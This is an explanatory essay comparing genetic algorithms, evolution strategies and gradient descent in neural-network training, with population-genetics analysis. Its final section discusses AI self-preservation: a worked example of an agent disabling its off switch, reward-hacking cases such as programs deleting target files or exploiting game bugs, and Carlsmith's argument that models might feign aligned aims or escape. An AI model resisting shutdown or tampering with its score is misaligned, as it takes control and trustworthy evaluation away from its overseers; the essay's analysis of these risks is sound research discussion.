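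Random search also beat ES on three games (Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing), DQN on three and A3C on six. Some of the networks it found appeared to play skillfully. In Frostbite, a player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, and earns a large reward for going inside. One random network completed the igloo, went straight in, and then did the same on a harder level. It scored 3,620, and its median over 200 games with different starts was 3,170, so its success did not depend on one lucky sequence of moves.

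If a random network can outscore a trained one, a high score doesn't show that a method can train four million weights well. Such and colleagues suggest that some games are easier than the low scores of leading methods had implied. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola note that Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio made the same point in 2001, when random guessing solved some benchmark problems of the time.

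This criticism most affects the GA's best results. The GA placed first on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, which are the only games on which random search beat DQN. Random search also beat A3C on all three. The GA beat ES on six games, but random search also beat ES on three of them. The other three were Asterix, Asteroids and Venture, and the GA's margin over ES on Asteroids was 6%.

### Walking robots and a deceptive maze

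The simulated humanoid was a harder test. The GA used a network with about 167,000 weights, 12,500 children per generation and 625 parents. It took about 1,500 generations for its median score to pass 6,000, the level that earlier researchers had treated as a solution, while ES took about 100. The difference in simulated experience was even larger, because the GA averaged each network's score over five episodes. Such and colleagues could not explain the gap, which surprised them because GAs had done well on earlier robot tasks with much smaller networks.

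Uber's researchers also built the Image Hard Maze, in which a wheeled robot sees the maze from above as an 84 × 84 pixel image. The robot's reward depends on its final straight-line distance to the goal. This reward is deceptive because the most direct routes lead into dead ends, and the robot has to move away from the goal to get out. The GA, with 20,000 children and 61 parents, got stuck in the second dead end.

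ES did worse than the GA. Eight of its ten runs stopped near the first dead end because the robot could not reliably get through a narrow corridor. The other two got through and then got stuck where the GA had. Such and colleagues attribute the difference to ES's smoothed objective, which averages the scores of a parent's copies. For example, if 5% of the copies pass the corridor and score 10 while the other 95% hit the wall and score 2, the average is 2.4. ES would favor another parent whose copies all stop short of the corridor and score 4. In the GA, if 5% of 20,000 children got through, that would be 1,000 networks, more than enough to fill all 61 parental places.

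To reach the goal, Such and colleagues used novelty search, an older method that Lehman and Stanley designed for deceptive problems. It ignores the reward during evolution and ranks each network by how different its behaviour is from what other networks have done. Here, the behaviour was the robot's final position. The novelty score was the average distance from that position to the 25 nearest final positions in the current population and an archive. Each network had a 1% chance of being added to the archive. Once many robots had ended up in a dead end, any robot that ended up there again received a low novelty score, so the population spread out until some robots found the goal.

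None of the other methods tested, including DQN and a close relative of A3C, reached the maze's goal. But Such and colleagues had not given those methods any extra means of exploration, and they acknowledge that doing so might have helped them match the result. In a companion paper, the same group found that novelty search also helped ES. The maze result therefore shows the value of changing what the algorithm rewards, which is possible with both genetic algorithms and ES.

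### Genetic algorithms on language models

Such and colleagues expected crossover and other established refinements to produce better GAs. Researchers have since applied GAs to transformers, but mostly to small models or to a small part of a model's weights. In 2024, Carmona, Jiang and Dong fine-tuned a transformer encoder with 9.5 million weights. Sun and colleagues summarise the results as usually weaker than those of the Adam optimiser.

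Garbus and Pollack (2025), in *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution*, evolved a complete transformer from random weights, which they believed nobody had done before. It had 99,507 weights and learned to predict the next token in simple children's stories. Each generation had 512 networks, of which the top 16 became parents. They compared three versions over 300 generations:

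- The first mutated all 99,507 weights directly and did worst.
- The second also mutated its weights directly but had only 11,671 of them, and did better.
- The third built each large weight matrix by multiplying two thin ones and mutated the thin ones, 75,955 numbers in all. It did far better than either.

The direct versions suggest that extra weights can make a GA's task harder, but the third version searched through far more numbers than the second and still performed better. Its random starting networks were already so good that the small version took hundreds of generations to match them. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the researchers generated networks rather than from selection. More weights also helped in their car-racing experiment, where the smaller network did significantly worse. None of the language models was competitive with published models trained with backpropagation.

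GAs have had more success at combining models that already work. Developers often fine-tune a language model by training small matrices added to its frozen weights, a method called LoRA. They can then merge several such models by averaging these matrices. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) started with ten specialised versions of Google's two-billion-weight Gemma 2 and evolved their LoRA matrices. Their algorithm, GENOME, uses crossover as well as mutation. In crossover, parents with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a child whose matrices are 60% of the first parent's plus 40% of the second's. GENOME keeps a set share of the fittest models and fills the remaining places at random, favouring better models.

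With 200 examples of a new task, their methods improved on the best starting model by up to 54.8%. But all ten specialists had been trained with backpropagation, so evolution was only used to find good mixtures of their existing skills. *EvoPref* (2026) describes earlier work that evolved both the proportions for mixing models and the way data flows through the merged model. It credits that work with state-of-the-art results without further training.

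There appears to be no published run from 2025 or 2026 in which a GA alone trained all of a language model's billions of weights. In *EA4LLM*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights using what they call an evolutionary algorithm. It is an ES rather than a GA, because its update is the score-weighted average of 30 noise vectors. They report that the loss fell steadily at every size. They compare memory use with that of gradient training, but they don't compare the final loss. *EOE* (2025) applies GA-style mutation to GPT-2 models with up to 1.56 billion weights, but it is a hybrid because it sets the size of the mutations from a running average kept by AdamW, a gradient-based optimiser.

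### Selecting perturbations of a pretrained model

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, is similar to a GA that stops after one generation. It makes several thousand copies of a pretrained model, adds different random noise to each, scores them all, and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. On models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation.

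Much of RandOpt's performance comes from voting, since the single best version did substantially worse than 50 voting together. Voting helped the other methods too. On Countdown, 2,000 perturbations of a model with seven billion weights reached 70% accuracy after 3.2 minutes on a large cluster. PPO, GRPO and ES reached about 79% on the same model and task when they also voted over 50 answers. On GSM8K, more of RandOpt's improvement came from putting answers in the required format (19.0 points) than from correcting wrong ones (12.3 points).

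Gan and Isola use RandOpt mainly to study pretrained models. The share of random perturbations that improved a task rose with model size, and most of the improved versions were specialists that did worse on other tasks. Without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero. Random search therefore works here for much the same reason as on Frostbite, where good solutions are common among the sampled networks because the game is easy. Here they are common because backpropagation has already trained the weights. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) keeps the selection and voting but adjusts the size of the noise for different parts of the network.

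### Why averaging scales better than copying

Petroski Such and colleagues did not establish why their GA fell so far behind on the humanoid, and later work has not settled the question. The mathematics of the two updates suggests an answer. If fitness is linear with gradient g, a mutation σε changes it by σ‖g‖ times a standard normal draw. The largest of 1,000 such draws averages about 3.2, so even a GA that bred only from its best child would gain about 3.2σ‖g‖ per generation.

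ES averages the noise from all 1,000 copies, so the parts that don't point along the gradient mostly cancel. By the alignment formula from the earlier section, an ES step of the same length as one mutation gains

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\;\times\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{d}}\;\times\lVert g\rVert \;=\; \sigma\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert \;\approx\; 32\,\sigma\lVert g\rVert \quad\text{for } n = 1{,}000,$$

provided that the network has many more weights than copies and the scores contain no noise. That is about ten times the GA's gain, or seven times if the copies form mirrored pairs. Extra copies also help ES more. It doubles its gain with four times as many, whereas the best of N improves so slowly that the GA would need more than ten billion.

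The gap widens if fitness curves downwards equally in a very large number of directions, because the fitness lost to curvature grows with the square of the step's length. A method with ten times the gain for a given step length then does best with a step ten times as long, and makes about a hundred times as much progress per generation. The gap is smaller when only a few directions matter, because averaging has less random error to remove. This may be why selecting whole perturbations works on pretrained models but not on untrained ones.

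The seed encoding also shows how little information selection adds. Picking one network from a population of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 300 generations of selection add only about 3,000 bits to a lineage, however many weights the network has. An ES update, by contrast, uses the scores of all the copies. Garbus and Pollack describe the general trade-off, in which updates that carry more information take more computation and communication. Without crossover, a network can combine two good mutations only if they arise one after the other in its lineage.

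A GA also has to keep several parents. For a model with three billion weights, 20 parents would take about 120 GB, while ES needs 6 GB for its one parent. Storing the parents as seeds saves space, but rebuilding one after 300 generations means generating three billion random numbers 300 times.

These calculations assume a locally smooth slope. Where the reward jumps, as at the corridor in the maze, keeping one exceptional network can work better than averaging it with many failures. Dailey and colleagues argue that ES does something similar in large language models, finding good candidates among its copies and moving towards them rather than estimating a gradient. Even if they are right, ES still blends the candidates into one parent, while a GA keeps each winner as a separate parent.

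The lack of GA results on large language models may also be because few people have tried. RandOpt suggests that a GA's first generation would already contain many improved models. Running the GA for more generations and comparing it with ES at equal computation would show whether the GA's copying does worse than ES's averaging in fine-tuning, as it did on the humanoid.

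## Selection pressure in gradient descent, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms

Population geneticists have equations for how fast selection changes a population. These equations apply wherever differences in fitness determine how many offspring each individual leaves, so they can describe populations of networks as well as animals. They show that an ES update can be both a selection step and a gradient estimate, and that the GA differs from ES and gradient descent mainly because it keeps separate lines of descent.

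### The Price equation and Lande's equation

Suppose a population has three members with trait values of 1, 2 and 3, which leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring. If the offspring inherit the trait exactly, their values are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and the average rises from 2 to 2.33. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives this change as a covariance. Write z for the trait, W for the number of offspring, and a bar for an average. Then

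$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z, W)}{\bar W} .$$

In the example, the covariance is 2/3 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the change is 1/3. The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. That term is zero on average if mutations are equally likely to raise or lower the trait.

Offspring seldom inherit a trait exactly. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* sets out the breeder's equation, which accounts for this by multiplying the effect of selection by the trait's heritability, the share of its variance that comes from inherited differences. If a farmer breeds only from animals that are 10 kg heavier than average and the heritability of weight is 0.3, the next generation will be about 3 kg heavier.

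In the 1970s, Russell Lande extended this reasoning to many traits at once:

$$\Delta \bar z \;=\; G\,\nabla \ln \bar W .$$

The gradient shows which change in the average traits would raise the logarithm of mean fitness fastest. The matrix G holds the traits' inherited variances and covariances, so a trait with no inherited variation doesn't respond to selection on it. Lande's equation assumes that the inherited part of the traits follows a normal distribution. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* argues that biologists can't take this for granted. ES meets this assumption by design because it draws its noise from a normal distribution.

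### An evolution strategy update as a step of selection

Treat each weight of a network as a trait and the perturbed copies in ES as the population. Suppose that fitness is positive and that each copy leaves offspring in proportion to its fitness. The average weights of the offspring are then

$$\frac{\sum_i F_i\,(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)}{\sum_i F_i} \;=\; \theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar F}\cdot\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

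The right-hand side is the update of Salimans and colleagues with learning rate α = σ²/F̄. For example, suppose a parent has a single weight of 0, and two copies with weights of 0.1 and −0.1 have fitnesses of 6 and 4. Six offspring then have a weight of 0.1 and four have −0.1, so their average weight is 0.02. With σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01/5 = 0.002, the ES formula also moves the parent to 0.02.

With many copies, the sum approaches the gradient of the smoothed objective J, as the earlier derivation showed, and F̄ approaches J itself. The average therefore moves by

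$$\Delta\theta \;=\; \sigma^2\,\frac{\nabla J}{J} \;=\; \sigma^2\,\nabla \ln J ,$$

which is Lande's equation with a variance of σ² for every weight. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, derives the same result and notes that Lande used the same argument for normally distributed traits.

ES therefore both estimates a gradient and selects among its copies. As σ shrinks, J approaches the unsmoothed fitness F, and the update points along the ordinary gradient. Taking the logarithm changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Gradient descent thus moves a network in the direction that selection would move the average of a large population clustered tightly around it.

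### Where the match with natural selection ends

The equations describe only how the average moves. After selection, a real population still consists of many individuals, and their spread may have changed. According to *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019), selection on a normally distributed population narrows it most in the directions where fitness curves downwards most sharply. OpenAI's ES instead replaces the population with its average and samples a new one around it with the same spread. Zhang and colleagues point out that in nature, hundreds or thousands of individuals never mate at once to produce a single new one.

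Trainers usually also subtract the average score from each copy's score, or replace the scores with ranks centred on zero. Copies that score below average then push the parent away from their own noise. In effect, they leave a negative number of offspring, which no organism can do, so the parallel with reproduction no longer holds for individual copies.

The learning rate is another difference. In Lande's equation, the population's variance sets the step size. Ridenhour shows that the average can overshoot a peak and move further away with each generation if the variance multiplied by the curvature of log mean fitness exceeds 2. The same limit prevents gradient descent with a high learning rate from settling in a sharp minimum. A single trait under selection towards a bell-shaped fitness peak of width ω never reaches this limit. If the trait is fully heritable, the average closes a fraction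 σ²/(ω² + σ²) of the remaining distance in each generation, which is always less than 1. ES can exceed the limit because the trainer chooses α separately from σ.

Fitting the Price equation is also weak evidence that an algorithm evolves in Darwin's sense, because the equation holds by definition for any change in an average caused by unequal reproduction. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses it to describe natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating with one formula. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer objects that this classifies algorithms but doesn't show which evolutionary process, if any, could carry them out.

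In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) tries to describe an evolutionary process that stochastic gradient descent simulates. He divides a large asexual population into many small groups and tracks the average weights of each. Selection moves a group's average along the gradient of log fitness, with the group's variance as the learning rate. Mutation increases that variance, so he limits it by following only a randomly chosen part of the group, which makes the average jump at random. If the group's variance stays constant, the variance of these jumps equals that of the mutations. On this account, gradient descent with the right amount of added noise simulates one evolving lineage.

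A single training run still captures only part of the evolution that Grimmer describes, because it follows one lineage. To recover the whole population, he has to run many lineages and weight each by its accumulated fitness. If two lineages start at the same size and one has 10% more offspring per generation, it will be about 117 times as large as the other after 50 generations. Gradient descent on a single network does not include this competition between lineages, and neither does ES.

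### How far a selected child moves along the gradient

A GA keeps several lineages and passes on whole mutations without averaging them. A calculation with the Atari settings of Such and colleagues shows how much this changes the direction of search. Each generation has about 1,000 children, the top 20 become parents, and the network has about four million weights.

Breeders call the average advantage of the selected individuals, in standard deviations, the selection intensity. If a fraction p of a normally distributed population becomes parents, and x is the cut-off that leaves that fraction above it, the intensity is

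$$i \;=\; \frac{\phi(x)}{p},$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For the top 2%, x is 2.05, φ(x) is 0.0484 and the intensity is 2.42.

Suppose fitness is linear, the scores contain no noise, and all the children come from equally fit parents. A child's fitness then depends only on how far its mutation moves it along the gradient. This distance has a standard deviation of σ, and the selected children move 2.42σ on average. But a mutation to four million weights has a length of about σ√4,000,000 = 2,000σ, nearly all of it perpendicular to the gradient, so the alignment of a selected mutation with the gradient is about 2.42/2,000, or 0.12%.

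Averaging the 20 selected mutations would keep the advance of 2.42σ but cut the sideways movement by a factor of √20, to about 447σ. ES does better still because it uses the scores of all 1,000 copies.

| Update | Alignment with the gradient | Sideways movement per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One selected child, as in the GA | 0.12% | 826 |
| Average of the 20 selected children | 0.54% | 185 |
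| ES with 1,000 independent perturbations | 1.6% | 63 |

With 500 mirrored pairs instead of 1,000 independent perturbations, the ES alignment would be 1.1%. Under the same assumptions, averaging the top 20 copies is as accurate as an ES estimate from about 117 copies (2.42² × 20), so discarding the other 980 wastes most of the information in their scores.

Because the alignment is low, only slightly more than half of a selected child's weights have moved in the helpful direction. If every weight has an equally strong effect on fitness, the split is about 50.05% helpful to 49.95% harmful. In a network of four million weights, the child was selected because of a difference of roughly 4,000 weights.

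Over many generations, the sideways movements partly cancel while the forward movements add up, as with successive ES updates. After 1,000 generations on a linear slope, a lineage would have moved 2,420σ forwards and about 63,000σ sideways, and the alignment of its total movement would have risen to 3.8%.

These alignments don't predict scores, because real fitness is not linear and how much sideways movement lowers it depends on its curvature. The assumption of equally fit parents matters less. Parents in a running GA differ somewhat in fitness, and this extra variation raises the advance per generation from 2.42σ to about 2.6σ.

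### Truncation without separate lineages

The GA differs from OpenAI's ES in two ways. It selects by truncation, so 98% of the networks have no influence on the next generation, and it leaves the winners separate. The canonical ES that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested on Atari has only the first of these features. It discards all but the best 50 of 798 copies, then averages the 50 into a single parent. If the jth best copy has noise εⱼ, the update is

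$$\theta_{t+1} \;=\; \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad w_j \;\propto\; \ln 50.5 - \ln j ,$$

with weights wⱼ that add up to 1. The best copy counts for about 8% of the average and the fiftieth for almost nothing.

For their network of 1.7 million weights, the linear calculation gives an alignment of about 0.9% for this update and 1.5% for OpenAI's version with ranks and mirrored pairs. Truncation loses some accuracy, but the two updates are much closer to each other than to a single selected child, whose alignment would be about 0.15% with the same cut-off. The two updates also had similar Atari scores.

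Chrabaszcz and colleagues also varied the number of parents from 10 to 400 and found that the best number differed between games. They first included a standard procedure for adapting σ, but removed it because it hardly changed σ in the few thousand updates they could run. The canonical version therefore kept σ fixed, as OpenAI's did.

These results suggest that truncation alone does not move ES far from gradient ascent, but they don't show that the two ES versions always behave alike. In Q\*bert, the canonical version's best five-hour run averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the best run of OpenAI's version averaged 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the canonical version learned to exploit a bug in one of the games. Three runs per game are too few to tell whether truncation made this discovery more likely.

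Averaging also restricts the kind of population an algorithm can maintain. In the toy network from the earlier sections, whose two weights should multiply to 5, the pairs (1, 5) and (5, 1) are both perfect. Their average is (3, 3), with an output of 9 and a fitness of −16. A GA can keep both pairs and continue searching from each, but averaging in ES is useful only if the copies are close enough together that the points between them are also good.

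### What separate lineages change

A line of descent in the GA depends on its best children, while ES climbs the average score. The GA therefore also favours parents whose children vary widely. Suppose half the parents have children who score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have children who score 9 with a standard deviation of 3. The cut-off for the top 2% is then about 14.3, and almost all the children above it come from the second group. ES would move towards the first kind of parent. Favouring wide variation can help when the high scores are repeatable and the next generation can build on them, but it also favours networks whose scores depend heavily on luck.

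#### Gaps and flat ground

Separate lineages also make it easier to cross regions of poor solutions. Suppose one child out of 1,000 lands beyond such a region and outscores the rest. In the GA, that child becomes a parent and may also become the elite. In ES with ranked rewards, its noise gets almost the same weight as that of the second-best copy, so it has little influence on the parent. Such and colleagues suggest that the GA may beat gradient-based methods on some games because it can jump over local optima. However, the GA can cross a distance longer than one mutation only if scores in between are flat enough for a lineage to cover it in several steps.

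When all the copies get the same score, ES with mirrored pairs and raw rewards doesn't move, but a GA has to choose its parents arbitrarily, so its lineages keep accumulating mutations and wander. Grimmer illustrates this with a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and zero at the walls. Mutation spreads a large population along the corridors until some members reach the exit, where fitness is higher. A GA with only 20 parents would explore much less of the maze at once.

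#### Neutral and harmful changes

A child inherits its parent's whole set of weights, so neutral and harmful changes can spread along with useful ones, which biologists call hitchhiking. The GA can't separate a harmful change from useful ones that arrived in the same mutation, though later mutations can reverse it. Without crossover, two lineages with different useful changes compete, and one usually displaces the other. Biologists have documented this in asexual populations and call it clonal interference. ES can add both changes to its parent in the same update, though it scales each down.

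ES also passes on neutral and harmful changes, but a trainer can reduce them by adding copies, as in the experiments on forgetting. The GA has no equivalent setting, because adding children raises the selection intensity only slowly and doesn't reduce the sideways movement in each mutation. A smaller σ does reduce it, but shortens the useful part of the mutation by the same proportion.

#### Lucky scores and elitism

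Under the simple assumptions used above, luck in the scores has the same average effect on both methods. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, their heritability is 0.25. The selected children then advance half as far along the gradient, 1.21σ instead of 2.42σ, and the alignment of the ES estimate is also halved. A single lucky score can have more effect in a GA, because the lucky network can produce generations of descendants, while a lucky ES copy contributes one noise vector among hundreds or thousands.

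Elitism can make this worse by preserving the lucky network unchanged. In the Atari experiments, Such and colleagues reduced the risk by retesting the previous elite alongside each generation's best candidates, so that it stayed only if it scored well again. In the example, averaging 30 further games would raise the heritability of the scores from 0.25 to 0.91. Unlike ES, elitism also prevents a good network from being lost when all its mutated offspring are worse.

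#### How long lineages stay separate

The GA's parents usually share a fairly recent ancestor. If the algorithm chose them at random, all 20 would on average descend from a single network about 38 generations earlier, and selection usually shortens this time. The runs of Such and colleagues lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations, so the final networks in each run almost certainly shared most of their history. The competing lineages are therefore fairly recent branches of one family, which limits how many different solutions the population can hold.

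### Mutating one network at a time

An algorithm in which networks inherit mutations can still behave much like gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied an algorithm with only one network. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, then either keeps the entire mutation or restores the previous weights. It always accepts a mutant with an equal or lower loss. If the loss rises by ΔU, it accepts the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes acceptance less likely.

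Suppose the mutations are small enough for the loss to be nearly linear. Helpful and harmful mutations are then equally common and equally large. If the algorithm accepted them all, the network would go nowhere on average. Rejecting some of the harmful ones leaves a net movement down the slope, which Whitelam and colleagues calculate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \;\approx\; -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U .$$

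This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Each actual step also contains random noise with a variance of about σ² per weight.

If the algorithm accepts only mutants that are no worse than their parent, it follows the rule that the Berlin students used on their jointed plate in 1964. On a straight slope, half the mutations then succeed and advance by an average of 0.80σ, so the expected progress per trial is 0.40σ. The average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness, much as ranking the scores in ES removes the effect of their size.

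Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. They started many runs from the same weights, used different random mutations in each, and averaged the resulting networks. For a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. For one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs had almost the same weights as the network that gradient descent produced.

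Individual runs scattered around this path. With a looser acceptance rule, a single run looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still resembled it. The correspondence therefore describes the expected direction of one lineage and doesn't guarantee that a particular run will end up where gradient descent would. It is exact only for vanishingly small mutations and fails when mutations are too large for the loss to be nearly linear.

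Grimmer argues that the result fails as a model of biology because the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics and has no basis in population genetics. This objection matters less for comparing algorithms. A process with mutation, inheritance and selective survival can follow the gradient on average, so those features alone don't mean that a training method will find different solutions from gradient descent.

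The result doesn't fully cover Uber's GA, because Whitelam and colleagues exclude populations whose members interact, and the GA's networks compete to become parents. The GA's mutations may also be too large for the result to apply. Whitelam and colleagues suggest testing this without computing a gradient, by reducing the mutation size, rescaling the time axis to match, and checking whether the learning curves coincide. Such and colleagues chose the mutation size, σ, for performance and didn't report this test, so it is unclear how much of their GA's behaviour noisy gradient descent would reproduce.

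The table compares the methods in their basic forms, using the four-million-weight example for the alignments.

| | Gradient descent | OpenAI's ES | Uber's GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | None needed | Noise in temporary copies | Mutations in separate networks |
| Use of the scores | Backpropagation differentiates the loss | Each score weights one copy's noise in an average | The ranking decides which networks have offspring |
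| What the next step inherits | One updated network | One updated parent | The elite and mutated copies of 20 parents |
| Performance that counts | The current network's | The copies' average | The best networks' |
| Alignment with the gradient | Exact for the batch of data | 1.6% with 1,000 independent copies | 0.12% for a selected child |
| Crossing a gap | Needs momentum or noise | Needs enough good copies on the far side | Can start from one good child |
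| Neutral and harmful changes | Mainly from mini-batch noise | Passed on, but reduced by averaging | Passed on in full with each selected mutation |
| Effect of one lucky score | Does not apply with a fixed loss | A small share of one update | Possibly a new line of descent |
| Lewontin's conditions | Not met | Met only if a share in the average counts as offspring | Met |

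## Whether these methods would favour models that protect themselves

Whether selection favours self-protection depends on what determines which individuals reproduce. A genetic algorithm meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but so does sheep breeding, which has made sheep tamer over the centuries.

### Survival in nature and scores in training

Natural selection favours self-protection directly, because fitness in nature consists of surviving and reproducing, not of a score that someone assigns. An antelope that flees from lions tends to live longer and leave more calves than one that doesn't, so the tendency to flee spreads. Heylighen adds that organisms compete for the same resources, which favours those that take as much as they can and keep it from others. He traces the desire for domination to this competition. People select AI systems for being useful, which he thinks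 makes them submissive and sycophantic instead, and he worries more about chatbots that confirm their users' unrealistic beliefs.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of selection in computers. In artificial selection, a researcher writes a fitness function, and the programs that score best on it reproduce. In natural selection, programs compete for memory and processor time without a fitness function, and those that manage to copy themselves spread. OpenAI's ES and Uber's GA both use a fitness function, which can reward any behaviour the trainer can measure, including obedience.

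Boudry and Friederich compare the selection of AI systems with domestication. Competition to breed can be ruthless even when a breeder selects the most docile animals, so they argue that intense selection need not produce aggressive creatures. They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it is less so when intelligent designers direct the changes, make large leaps, or borrow features from other lineages. Uber's GA is a mixed case by these standards. Its mutations are small and random and each network has one parent, as in much of nature, but a person decides what counts as success.

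In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that AI agents may persist more easily if they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He is discussing finished systems, whose persistence can depend on many things besides a score. In a training run, however, the algorithm determines what persistence depends on.

### What each algorithm rewards

In ES, a pseudo-offspring that somehow delayed its own deletion would have no more influence on the next parent than its score gave it.

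The GA copies networks, but a network can affect its own copying only through its score. The Atari networks could output only joystick moves, so they had no other way to affect it.

Suppose that 10% of a GA's networks resist being switched off, that their offspring inherit this behaviour, and that it has no effect on the score. On average, 10% of the 20 parents will then resist too. The share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points per generation, and the behaviour eventually dies out or spreads to every network. The chance that it spreads to every network is 10%, its starting share. A GA can therefore end up with self-protective networks by luck, but it doesn't favour them.

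The result changes if resistance affects the score. In a genetic algorithm where the top 2% of networks become parents, a rare behaviour that raises a network's score by half a standard deviation makes it about three times as likely to become a parent, while one that lowers the score by the same amount makes it about a quarter as likely. ES and gradient descent respond to the score less abruptly, but they also strengthen self-protection when it raises the score and weaken it when it lowers the score.

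One ES agent trained on Q\*bert illustrates how little survival matters by itself. It learned to jump off the edge of the platform so that an enemy would follow. This earned points for killing the enemy, and because of a bug, the game didn't count the jump as a lost life. The agent repeated the jump until the game reached its limit of 100,000 frames.

### When self-protection raises the score

This reassurance holds only to the extent that the score measures what its designers intended. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes several cases involving GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. One candidate made a sorting program always return an empty list, which the tests accepted as correctly sorted. When the tests limited processor time, other candidates slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

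In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched target files on the same machine. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. The deletion gave that candidate no advantage over the others, so selection had not favoured it for tampering. The case shows that a program with access to the system that evaluates it can accidentally make its score stop reflecting its performance.

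A model that could edit its own score, or copy its weights to another machine, would no longer depend on the trainer's judgement. But gradient descent, like these methods, rewards manipulation that raises the score. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) suggests that training a model mainly on whether its final answer is correct may encourage it to work around obstacles, even when that means ignoring instructions. Self-preserving behaviour could then arise as a side effect of learning to finish tasks. There is little evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking, as the experiment with short answers showed.

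#### Staying in operation

In long episodes, an agent that earns points for working has an incentive to stay on, because it earns none after someone switches it off. Suppose it earns one point per step for up to 1,000 steps, and its operator will switch it off after step 100 unless it disables the switch. If it loses 150 points for disabling the switch, doing so still gives it a total of 850 points instead of 100. ES and a GA score an agent by its total for the episode, so both would favour disabling the switch.

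A policy-gradient method that doesn't discount later rewards would do the same. But with a typical discount of 1% per step, all the points after step 100 are worth only about 100 at that step, fewer than the model would lose by disabling the switch. In this case the evolutionary methods would favour self-protection and the gradient method would not. The difference comes from how much later rewards count towards the score, which a trainer can change under either approach.

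Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that models that care only about their reward in the current episode might also pretend to share their trainers' aims, or try to escape, if this would increase the reward. He considers this especially likely in long episodes. The wider claim that staying in operation helps with almost any goal is known as instrumental convergence. In Quillette, Boudry objects that this claim rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. The example with the switch does not depend on those assumptions, because the reward itself favours staying on.

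#### Rare discoveries

A GA may be better than ES at keeping a form of self-protection that is hard to find. Suppose one of 30 perturbed copies of a language model disables its off switch and is the only one to earn a reward. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, that reward has a z-score of about 5.4, and the ES parent takes on about 9% of the copy's perturbation. If the behaviour needs nearly the whole perturbation, the new parent won't show it, and the next 30 copies probably won't either. In a GA, that copy's children would start with the entire perturbation.

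This advantage applies to every rare behaviour that scores well. A GA would be just as good at keeping an unusually safe way of doing the task if that way scored as highly.

### Population-based training

Some training methods combine gradient descent with selection between lineages. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained 10 to 80 networks at once by reinforcement learning, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. In one version, whenever a network had trained for a set number of steps, the algorithm ranked it against the others by recent rewards. If it was in the bottom 20%, the algorithm replaced its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%, multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continued training.

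On a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks, a population of 40 networks averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 trained separately with random settings. Part of the gain came from luck, because when one network happened to explore a useful part of its environment, copying quickly spread its weights to others.

Population-based training (PBT) resembles biological evolution more than ES does, because a network persists until a better one replaces it and successful networks leave descendants. Unlike an animal's offspring, however, these descendants inherit what their parent learned. PBT still uses a score to decide which networks to copy, but that score can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves, so selection can favour behaviour that gradient descent does not.

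Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this possibility in what may be the closest existing experiment to the question of self-protection. Their simplest agent repeatedly plays a game against its own past self. It chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
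|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward on the next move by a whole point. The researchers trained the agent with REINFORCE and counted only the immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect, and it almost always did. When they added population-based training (PBT) and kept the rewards the same, the agents often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

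This happens because PBT compares whole agents. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per move and one that always defects earns −0.5, so PBT copies the cooperators, even though each could earn more on its next move by defecting. Cooperation here means giving up reward now to be better off later, and self-protection often involves the same trade-off.

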